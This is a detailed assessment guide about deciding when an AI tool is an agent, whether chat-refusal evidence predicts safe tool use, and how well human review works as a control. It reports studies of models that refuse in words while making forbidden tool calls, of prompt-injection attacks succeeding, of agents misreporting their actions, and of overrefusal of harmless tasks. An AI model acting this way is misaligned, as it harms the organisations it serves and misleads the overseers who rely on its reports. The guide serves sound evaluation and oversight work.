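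**The email workflow** has a model write a message whenever a ticket closes, then sends it to the person who made the request. The steps never vary, so it isn't an agent under *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, which excludes fixed scripts. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) says the new feature of agents is that they can take actions a human operator hasn't explicitly defined, which this workflow can't do. It also has no discretion in the sense of NIST's definition.

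These verdicts are reasonable, but an instrument for task-bounded human use does not cover the workflow. If the model writes that 40 headsets are on their way, the message goes out in the agency's name before anyone has read it. A team that stops after deciding the system is not an agent will leave it without a suitable assessment.

Whether a research agent counts as an agent depends on the meaning of "action". Feng and colleagues count fetching information from a website as an action. The six-property test requires an ability to affect the environment, and reading a page hardly does that. Yet *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* gives deep research agents as its example of autonomous agents, a type to which it regularly attributes all six properties. It also lets question-answering assistants qualify for minimal agency with only a goal and perception, because it treats action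 as not applicable to them. This is convenient for a form that has to cover every product, but it drops a property that the original test requires.

The research agent belongs in the assessment because it reads text written by strangers and chooses its next step based on that text. If it can also see internal documents, it could send their contents to a website in the web address it requests. Assessing it on the same terms as a purchasing agent would be excessive, though. The separate boxes for authority and autonomy allow a better entry, "agent, read-only".

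### A boundary or a scale

A yes-or-no boundary is easy to audit. If the clause covers any system with permission to change records, an auditor can ask for the list of permissions and check it in an afternoon, and two auditors will usually agree. With a graded scale, someone would have to justify scoring a system 3 rather than 4.

When a single cutoff decides whether a system gets the full assessment for agents or none of it, project teams with a system near the cutoff have a reason to add a token approval step and call their agent an assistant. The cutoff can also be set too high. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, reports that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, so a clause limited to "fully autonomous systems" would leave out most of the systems it was probably written for.

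A graded scale follows the risk more closely because the rating can change when someone switches off approvals or raises a spending limit. It also gives people more to disagree about. The TrustX paper, which uses the six properties and the five levels alongside its own scoring rubric, acknowledges that users may interpret its criteria differently and get different results.

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. On one of the scales in *Defining AI Agents*, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and takes part only when a person invokes it. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant at level 3 and the agent leads. Another scale runs from systems that can do a single automated task to those that can do a range of them, so it measures breadth rather than supervision. An assessor can't interpret a vendor's claim that its product is "only level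 2" without knowing which scale the vendor used.

A risk assessment instrument can use both a yes-or-no test and a graded scale. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) proposes minimum requirements for calling something an agent, along with a spectrum across several dimensions. For risk work, a yes-or-no question is best for choosing the instrument, because someone has to be able to check that choice later. Grades of authority and autonomy are better for deciding how much scrutiny the system then gets.

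### A decision procedure

The steps below rely on what an assessor can observe rather than on the product's name or the vendor's description, because vendors use "assistant", "copilot" and "agent" for many kinds of systems.

1. **List what the system can change.** Ask the administrators of each connected system which accounts and permissions the tool holds there. Count sending a message as a change. Record the most serious change that those permissions allow, or "none".
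2. **Find out what chooses the next step.** Run a task several times with small complications, such as an item that is out of stock, and compare the records of tool calls. If the model selects the tools or their order, the system is an agent, even if it can only read. If the program follows the same sequence every time, it is not.
3. **See what happens when nobody intervenes.** Submit a task in a test copy and leave it alone. Note whether a person had to start the task and which actions took effect without approval. Where the system does wait, check that the approver is a human being, and find out who can turn the approvals off.
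4. **Record the autonomy level.** Name the scale and state the conditions under which the level holds, including the tools, the data and any spending limit.
5. **Choose the route.**
   - If a person starts each task, the sequence is fixed and nothing changes until a person acts, an instrument for task-bounded human use fits.
   - If the model chooses its own steps, that instrument is not enough by itself.
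   - If the sequence is fixed but the system starts by itself or its actions take effect without approval, it isn't an agent, but the assessor still has to add questions about what happens when nobody reads the output.

At the equipment desk, the assessor's first step is to find what the tool can access, which includes a purchasing account that the agency's register of AI tools doesn't list. In the second step, the tool finds that a monitor is out of stock and picks a different one. In the third, a test order goes through while the clerk is at lunch, but an order above the spending limit is held until she approves it. The assessor writes: "Agent. Authority: updates tickets and places catalogue orders up to the spending limit. Autonomy: level 4 (Feng), for requests from staff; a clerk approves only orders above the limit."

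## Testing whether safety results from chat hold for actions

The assessor at the equipment desk now has to assess an agent, using safety evidence collected when the system was a drafting assistant. The main item is the vendor's refusal record, in which the model declined nearly all the harmful requests that testers typed into a chat window. Many assessment instruments accept such a record as evidence that a model is safe. The assessor has to decide how much weight to give it now that the system has a purchasing account.

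Several teams have tested whether refusal in chat carries over to tool calls, and they mostly find that it does so only partly. The same model produces both the replies and the tool calls, but developers mostly teach refusal by training on written answers, and a tool call is a different sort of output.

### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) includes 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three. The first prompt in each set makes a request in ordinary chat. The second makes the same request of a model with tools, such as a tool for starting a wire transfer or changing a student's grade. The third also gives the model tools, and adds the kind of pressure people use to talk a model out of its safety training. The sets cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and half the sets (384) contain a harmful request.

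A program checks every tool call against a list of 20 forbidden actions, one for each tool, and marks any match as unsafe. For example, a call fails if it requests protected health data or enters "skip_approval" as the approval ticket. The program flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of the runs with harmless requests, depending on the model, so false alarms explain little of the results that follow.

The main measure is conditioned divergence. Among the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, it is the share for which the same model makes an unsafe call once it has tools:

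*conditioned divergence* = (refused in chat **and** unsafe with tools) ÷ (refused in chat)

Requests that the model accepted in chat don't count, so a model can't get a bad figure merely because it rarely refuses anything.

Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, or 75%. When it had tools and an ordinary prompt, about 150 of those 289 requests led to an unsafe call. This is a conditioned divergence of 52%, and someone who had read only the chat results would have expected none of these unsafe calls.

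The table gives results for all five models under ordinary prompting. The last column is calculated from the published rates by subtraction and isn't in the paper.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe call where the model had not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
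| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

In every model, a request was less likely to end in an unsafe call if the model had refused it in chat. A chat refusal is therefore some evidence about actions, although for Qwen it is very weak evidence. The overall refusal rate is less useful for comparing models, since Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. (Llama's row is the least certain. In a later experiment on 300 harmful prompts with tools, its unsafe rate starts at 61%, compared with 29% in the main results.)

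Command R's low figure seems to reflect mainly how rarely it used tools. The model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools less often on harmless requests, at 40% compared with 83% for Llama. A vendor who made Command R better at using tools might therefore make it less safe.

The added pressure in the third prompt had less effect than the tools did. It raised Qwen's divergence from 52% to 66% and Mistral's from 29% to 35%, left Llama's and Command R's unchanged, and slightly lowered Gemma's.

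### Safety wording in the system prompt

A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that an organisation gives a model before any user request. Gupta and colleagues tested a neutral prompt, one with explicit safety reminders, and one that encouraged the model to use its tools. The reminders reduced conditioned divergence in every model, though by very different amounts. Gemma's rate fell from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%. Qwen's remained high, falling from 63% to 39%, and Mistral's fell only from 25% to 23%. The prompt encouraging tool use raised Mistral's rate to 49%.

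Adding safety reminders takes little effort, so the agency should do it, but it can't know how much they help until it tests them on its own model. The results also suggest that a change to the system prompt should trigger a review of the assessment's scope, a trigger few instruments include. A manager who adds "always complete the order where possible" to make the tool more useful may also change how safe it is.

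The team also looked for the cause inside the models and found, in each one, a pattern of internal activity that differs between harmful and harmless requests. The pattern was weaker in the presence of tools in four of the five models, and a weak pattern predicted unsafe calls fairly well. When the researchers restored it to its level in chat, between 13% and 34% of the unsafe calls became safe in four models, and 90% did in Gemma. Usually the model stopped calling tools instead of making a safer call. Like the behavioural results, this suggests that whatever produces refusals in chat also influences actions somewhat, but not enough to rely on.

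The study has several limits:

- The models are open ones with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so they are smaller and older than the leading commercial systems.
- Each "agent" is only a model with a list of tools. It has no planning component or memory, and the researchers score the calls without carrying them out.
- The prompts for models with tools name specific tools, while the chat prompts don't mention any. Some of the gap may come from this difference in wording, as the team acknowledges.

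Given the last point, the gap could be smaller at the equipment desk than in the experiment, because staff there ask for a monitor and never name a tool. But a real agent also takes many steps, which gives it more chances to make an unsafe tool call.

### Refusing in words while acting

Larger commercial models show a similar problem. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026. The tests covered six regulated domains (pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure), with seven scenarios in each where a user asks for something forbidden. In five of the seven, the user tries a trick to get round the model's safety training, and in the other two the user asks plainly. They ran each scenario with neutral, safety-reinforced and tool-encouraging system prompts, and varied the phrasing and the monitoring.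 With control scenarios and repeats, this gave 17,420 usable runs.

The table shows the share of runs, without the controls, in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
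| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The study compares a model's words with its actions in the same run. It has no separate chat run, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as having one. A run is a "GAP" case if the model makes a forbidden call and its final written answer then refuses and reveals no personal data. Under the safety-reinforced prompts, 219 such cases remained, and all six models had some.

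That is about 5% of the roughly 4,500 runs with those prompts. But a GAP case requires a refusal, so the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is a more useful measure. With safety wording, that share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. With wording that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused, or 79%.

Some of these cases are less alarming than others. The tool calls come before the final answer, so a model may have looked up a patient's record, realised that it shouldn't share the contents, and declined. In most of the domains, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, so this scores the same as a deliberate evasion. A late refusal does limit the harm when the tool only reads data. It wouldn't help at the equipment desk, where the agency would still have to pay for the laptops the model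 had already ordered.

Claude's results come closest to showing that safety in chat carries over to actions in a commercial model, but they have the same weakness as Command R's. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. In runs where a model did use a tool, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. An agent built to place orders has to use its tools, so the figures from those runs are probably the better guide to its safety.

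### Harm without a harmful request

In both studies, a user asks for something harmful, and the model has a chance to refuse. Most requests to the equipment desk are ordinary ones, such as a request for a monitor. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where the user's request is innocent and the danger comes from prompt injection. Its 120 cases are set in realistic professional workspaces, with an attacker's text in a file of working instructions, an email or a web page.

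Over 2,520 trials with five models, the share of attacks that fully succeeded ranged from 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% for GPT-5.1. Success also depended heavily on the kind of action. Sonnet never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, but it leaked data in 65% of the cases where the attack called for it. An assessor deciding what permissions to give needs to know about this difference, which one overall score would hide.

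The paper concludes that models which refuse harmful requests in chat comply at these rates as agents. Its main results don't include a chat run of the same cases, so they don't show how much less safe the models are as agents than in chat. They do show that a model's record of refusing harmful requests covers only part of the risk, since an agent that refuses every harmful request from its users can still do harm that nobody asked for.

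Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet in three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools and files. The attack success rate was 40.0% in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. With 120 cases, these differences could be partly due to chance. Still, the framework affects which text reaches the model and in what form, so results from one framework are only weak evidence about another.

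### Training after the test

A vendor may also fine-tune a model (train it further) to make it better at using tools. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, measured how this affects safety. They fine-tuned three open models on harmless examples of web browsing and code writing, and two commercial models on the code examples only.

All five models then completed more harmful tasks. On web tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate rose from 24% to 62% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 14% to 57%. On code tasks, the completion rate of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 50% to 78%, and its refusal rate fell from 20% to 3%.

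Part of the increase probably comes from skill, because an agent that gets better at browsing the web will also finish more of the harmful tasks it attempts. After the training, two of the three open models refused slightly more harmful web tasks but completed two to four times as many as before. In the other cases, refusals fell, so the training also seems to have weakened the models' tendency to refuse.

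A vendor may fine-tune a model without changing its name. If the equipment desk's vendor fine-tuned its model on purchasing tasks, refusal results from before that training apply to a different model. The assessor should ask which version the testers used and whether the vendor has trained it since. Hahm and colleagues found a partial remedy, in which software starts each of the agent's responses with a carefully chosen phrase. This considerably raised refusals of harmful tasks with little loss of ability on ordinary ones, but a vendor would have to know about the problem before applying it.

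### Where safety did carry over

The most encouraging result comes from *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026). The researchers gave seven small open models a tool that fetches a web page, and asked them to use a page for a harmful purpose. They then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training contained no tool calls, so any change in the models' tool use had to come from learning to refuse in writing.

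In three of the models, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points. These models still used the tool on at least 95% of harmless requests, so they hadn't just stopped using it. This is good evidence that training on text can affect actions.

The training didn't work reliably, though. In the other four models, it also damaged ordinary tool use, and two of them stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. The three successes were only partial. Llama-3.1-8B initially called the tool for about 70% of harmful requests, so after a 20-point fall it still called it for about half. The team used one training recipe, ran it once per model, and tested only a read-only tool. It is unknown whether a similar gain would appear with a tool that spends money.

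The same study shows that counting only tool calls can miss harmful responses, so an assessor needs to check both what the agent does and what it writes. Mistral-7B called the tool for just 8% of the harmful requests, but it often gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge instead. Across all the requests, 67% ended in a harmful response.

### Whether the danger is visible in the text

These experiments leave open whether better training could close the gap. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that it can't, because using refusal to make actions safe is a category error. Their argument runs as follows:

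1. Some harm lies in the output itself. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asked for them, so a model can learn to recognise such text and prevent the harm by not producing it.
2. The harm from an action depends on authority. If auth(*a*) is the authority that an action *a* uses, and *A* is the authority that the user granted, the action goes too far whenever auth(*a*) ⊄ *A*, meaning that it uses some authority outside the grant. It also matters whether the instruction came from the user or from an attacker's text.
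3. Neither the grant nor the true origin of the instruction appears in the text of the action.
4. A model trained to tell safe text from unsafe text can therefore learn only surface signs of danger, such as suspicious words.

At the equipment desk, a tool call might order ten laptops for delivery to a private house. The order is fine if the head of IT has arranged for a remote team to collect them there, but it may be theft if nobody has. The tool call can be identical in both cases, so no amount of training on such calls would enable a model to tell them apart.

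A refusal score also misses excessive use of authority. An agent asked to tidy one folder might complete the task with access to only that folder or to the whole account. It refuses nothing either way, so its score is the same. Li and Zhao would replace the score with three separate questions: whether the agent did the task, whether it stayed within its authority, and whether it resisted an attacker's instructions. They want software outside the model to enforce least privilege by checking each action against the permissions the agent was given.

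The position paper bases its case on its reading of three earlier studies. In one, a model trained to resist prompt injection carried out unauthorised account deletions in 78% of attacks that presented the deletion as a routine test, while the same model without that training refused. In another, which involved no attacker, models used only the minimum privileges needed from start to finish on fewer than 15% of requests.

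Li and Zhao then offer two claims as open to refutation. The first is that safety training can make an agent less safe. The second is that training a model on inputs and outputs can't teach it action safety, only something that correlates with action safety.

#### The reply from AgentAlign

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, provide a useful test, because they trained models to refuse harmful tasks in the setting where agents work. They started from the familiar gap. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused close to 90% or more of the harmful requests on a chat benchmark, but only 18% and 9% of those on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. (The two benchmarks contain different requests, so this is a looser comparison than the one with matched sets.)

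The team then trained three small open models on nearly 19,000 examples. These included harmful tasks paired with refusals and harmless tasks paired with the steps needed to complete them. The results on AgentHarm were as follows.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before → after | Harmless tasks refused, before → after | Score on harmless tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0% → 80% | 0% → 3% | 69% → 63% |
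| Qwen-2.5-7B | 22% → 86% | 0% → 6% | 53% → 64% |
| Functionary-Small | 53% → 89% | 1% → 13% | 46% → 54% |

These are large gains, and two of the models also became better at harmless work. But the models refused some legitimate tasks, and they refused more when the team added an instruction to the prompt to refuse harmful requests. With that instruction, Qwen refused 97% of harmful tasks and 29% of harmless ones.

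Li and Zhao's first claim still holds, because it is only that safety training *can* backfire, and one example is enough to support that. But AgentAlign shows that safety training doesn't have to backfire, so an agency would be wrong to conclude that an agent is better without it. Li and Zhao go too far when they suggest that external checks are a reason to remove it.

The second claim is harder to test with AgentAlign because the harmful tasks are openly malicious. In one, the agent is told to find, download and run software for knocking a website offline. This is close to the kind of harm that Li and Zhao agree a model can learn to recognise. None of the tasks depends on whether the user had permission to make the request. AgentAlign therefore shows that training can teach an agent to refuse obviously harmful tasks, but it does not address the harder problem of authority.

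Another reply is that an organisation can state in the text some of what the agent is authorised to do. The equipment desk could write the agent's limits in the system prompt, including the rule that orders go only to the agency's own buildings. The model could then detect that the order for a private house breaks the rules. This weakens the third step of the argument, but models follow such instructions unevenly, as the experiments with safety wording showed. And if a ticket claims that the head of IT has approved an exception, the model can't tell from the ticket whether that's true, although software can check for the approval in the purchasing system.

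Cartagena and Teixeira tested outside enforcement in some of their runs, using software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as without it, though the study could not have detected a change smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points. With neutral prompts, the share of runs that leaked personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. Such enforcement would not have stopped the order for 40 headsets, which was within the agent's permissions.

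### What an assessor may reuse

Chat evidence still has its uses after a tool becomes an agent, since agents write text as well as taking actions.

| Evidence from chat | Use in assessing the agent |
|---|---|
| Tests of the accuracy and tone of drafts | Reuse for the messages the agent writes, if the model and the task are the same. Test the contents of its orders separately. |
| Tests for abusive or dangerous text | Reuse for the agent's written answers, if its model and system prompt haven't changed. |
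| A high refusal rate | Don't count it as evidence that the agent will hold back from harmful actions. |
| A low refusal rate | Treat it as a warning. In all five of Gupta and colleagues' models, unsafe calls were more common for requests that the model had not refused in chat. |
| Any result from before the vendor's latest training | Set it aside until someone has repeated the test. |

A vendor may also have tested the agent's actions directly. Those results are much more useful than chat results, provided that the model version, tools, system prompt and framework match the ones the agency will use. The assessor should also ask how often the agent used its tools, since some models looked safe because they did little. The method of comparing what a model says with what it does can be applied to later models, but the percentages above should not go into a form as estimates for them, because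 the newest models in those experiments date from early 2026.

The equipment desk can run such a test in a copy of its system that sends no orders to suppliers. The assessor writes requests that break the purchasing rules, such as one for delivery to a private house or one that splits a large order to stay under the limit. Each is paired with a permitted request that is identical except that a real approval is on record. The test uses the same system prompt the agent will have in deployment, and the assessor counts the orders it places rather than relying on its replies. The permitted requests are included so that an agent that never orders anything can't pass.

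The number of requests matters too. If an agent places no improper orders in *n* independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 60 attempts without a failure, the rate could still be 5%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts. The attempts have to differ in the ways that real requests do, so repeating one request 300 times doesn't count.

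## Checking whether human review still works as a control

If the equipment desk's agent places improper orders in that test, the project team may answer that a clerk approves its orders anyway. The assessor then has to decide how much risk the clerk's approval removes.

### What a reviewer needs

Human review reduces risk only if the reviewer has:

- time to check each item properly
- information about the original request and the proposed action, from a source other than the system's own summary
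- enough knowledge of the work to recognise a mistake
- the power to stop the action
- a moment to use that power before the action takes effect

A drafting assistant provides most of these without anyone planning it. The clerk has just read the request, she knows the purchasing rules, and nothing happens until she presses "send".

An agent removes the last condition, because it acts as soon as it has chosen an action unless someone builds in a pause. It also produces more items, which leaves the reviewer less time for each. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that an overseer has to follow the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools, the values it passes to them and its exchanges with other agents, all of which appear faster than a person can read. Agents can also give misleading accounts of what they did.

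Reviewers can gradually lose the skills they need to oversee a system. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them. Their evidence comes largely from older automation and early studies of generative AI, so it's uncertain how quickly people who oversee agents lose these skills.

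Reviewers usually keep the formal authority to stop the agent, but their workload can discourage them from using it. For example, a clerk who rejects an order may have to place it by hand, which gives her a reason to press "approve" when other requests are waiting.

Under the EU AI Act, the people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to notice anomalies, avoid relying too much on the system, interpret its outputs and override them. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks contain little about whether anyone can realistically do this at each decision. Oregon's wording, "appropriate human review", leaves the agency to judge whether reviewers can.

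### One hour of review

To see how volume affects review, suppose a reviewer needs 3 minutes per item, 5% of items contain an error, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the items they check.

| Per day | Drafting assistant | Agent, one hour of review | Agent, full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items produced | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Items reviewed | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Reviewing time | 1 hour | 1 hour | 20 hours |
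| Errors produced | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 0.8 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Errors left uncaught | 0.2 | 19.2 | 4 |

The earlier formula for wrong orders assumed that the clerk checks every item. If she checks only a share *s* of *N* items, with error rate *e* and catch rate *c* as before, the number of uncaught errors is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *s* × *c*).

The clerk checks the agent's work as carefully as she checked the drafts, but *s* has fallen from 1 to 0.05. Reviewing everything would take nearly three full-time clerks, and they would still miss four errors a day.

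A manager might instead tell the clerk to approve all 400 actions within the hour, which gives her nine seconds for each. If she then caught only 10% of the errors, 18 would get through, barely fewer than if she had checked 20 items properly. The agency's records would still show that a person had approved every action.

### What users of coding agents do

Most measurements of approval come from programming, where people have used agents most. In a usage study by Anthropic, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all agent tool calls through the company's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

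Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required users' approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Experienced users also approve fewer steps individually. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users do interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users, so some of them now monitor the agent instead of approving each step.

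Reviewers who approve 97% of items may still be reading them. With the assumed figures above, a clerk who reads every item and catches 80% of the errors would approve 96% of the items. To find out whether reviewers are checking carefully, someone has to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

Anthropic paid for a test of this kind, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 professional testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check, in which another model judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped six commands that the automatic check allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

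The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth request sooner.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a clerk who answers for a budget may be more careful than they were. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect preferences rather than danger, but people do seem to read a plan more closely than a command.

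### Errors that look like finished work

A wrong order for headsets is harder to recognise than a dangerous command because nothing about it looks alarming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors of this sort in *Looks Fine to Me*, giving 36 people six Python programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

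Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's assurance that an item looked fine is therefore poor evidence that it has no defects.

Several of the study's other results bear on the conditions for review:

- Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.
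- Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. At the equipment desk, knowledge of the purchasing rules probably matters more than familiarity with the tool.
- When a hidden defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only a hint that alertness fades quickly.
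- The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Feedback may have helped, as may practice.

Better displays have not solved the information problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held only two. An equipment desk ticket written by the ordering agent could mislead a clerk in the same way.

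The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A vendor's improved dashboard may therefore save reviewers time without making their review more reliable.

These studies are small, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on overseeing AI relies heavily on artificial checking tasks or on theory. Records from ordinary work are a useful supplement.

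### When output doubles

The most detailed records come from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

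| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This looks much like the clerk's hour, since people did about as much visibly careful review as before but it covered a smaller share of the work.

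He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. The revert rate, which is the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, also fell slightly. A manager could easily present these figures as proof that review still worked.

The merge rate can't show whether human review still works, because it would stay high if the code were good and also if reviewers had stopped reading. The revert rate is better evidence because it reflects what happened after approval. He et al. take the steady revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But people revert only the errors they notice and think worth undoing, so the rate misses defects that emerge slowly or make code harder to maintain. A steady rate can also hide a growing number of errors. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 40%, though more slowly than output.

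Flat rates also can't show what kept the quality up. Automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer did, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much. At the equipment desk, the equivalent figure is the share of orders that teams send back, which will stay flat if teams store the spare headsets instead of returning them.

Records from other organisations are mixed on how often people review AI-assisted code. Among 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61%, though people may look at a change without leaving a trace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, human review was typically 8.1 percentage points less common for AI-assisted pull requests than for others, but the gap disappeared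 after adjustment for who contributed them. For operators of fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Some evidence also points to closer review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from people. He and colleagues found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones. Comment counts need careful interpretation, since agents wrote 72% of the review comments in the open-source sample. Using AI does not by itself seem to make reviewers careless. The decline in review is clearest where the volume of work has outgrown the number of available reviewers.

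### Where the checking goes

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, claim that when people stop watching each step, checking moves into the software around the model. That software has to limit what the agent may do, record its actions, pause it, check the results and help repair mistakes. They call it the reduced-supervision paradox that an agent is useful because nobody has to watch it, but the less anyone watches, the more depends on that software.

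To see how much of this an outsider can verify, they examined 63 public sources about agents, made up of 46 research papers and 17 other documents such as technical manuals and governance frameworks. The table shows how many of these sources described each function clearly.

| Function | Clear in how many of 63 sources |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent acts through | 40 |
| What record it leaves | 37 |
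| Where it pauses before a consequential action | 6 |
| Whether the checker is independent of the agent | 4 |
| How someone can undo or repair an action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

Forty more sources described some kind of pause or review without enough detail about when it happened or which actions it covered. A general reference to a "human in the loop" counted only as partial.

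The counts suggest that an assessor will seldom learn from published material whether a vendor's review step comes in time, and will have to ask the vendor. The counts don't show that agents lack these controls, because one person did the main coding, the sample was not random, and there is little reason for a research paper about tool use to describe a complaints procedure.

Shi and DiFranzo also warn that people can mistake a detailed log for control. The equipment desk could have a perfect record of the order for 40 headsets and no way to stop it. Lack of independence is another weakness, because a second model may miss the same problems as the first, and a person who sees only the agent's summary relies on the agent's account of events.

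### The case against approving every step

These problems are not a reason to have people approve more actions. Shi and DiFranzo argue that constant requests lead people to approve them out of habit, and that agents should pause before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse. The Decoder reports that Anthropic opposes rules requiring manual approval of every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic has an interest in this view because it sells agents, but the arithmetic supports it.

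Suppose that 20 of the agent's 400 daily actions are orders that the supplier won't cancel, and the rest are ticket updates and orders that someone can reverse. If the clerk reviews only the irreversible orders, she can check all of them in her hour. At the same error rate, an average of one of these orders is wrong each day and she misses 0.2, as with the drafts. The other 19 errors go through, but someone can correct them later. This arrangement depends on sorting the actions correctly, because an irreversible order labeled reversible gets no review.

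Automatic checks can cover some of the remainder. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not all be due to the check. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17%. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. Anthropic says that the check does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

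Such a check would probably pass the order for 40 headsets, but a simple rule that holds any order for more than ten of one item would stop it. It would still let through an order for five headsets instead of four, but one extra headset costs little.

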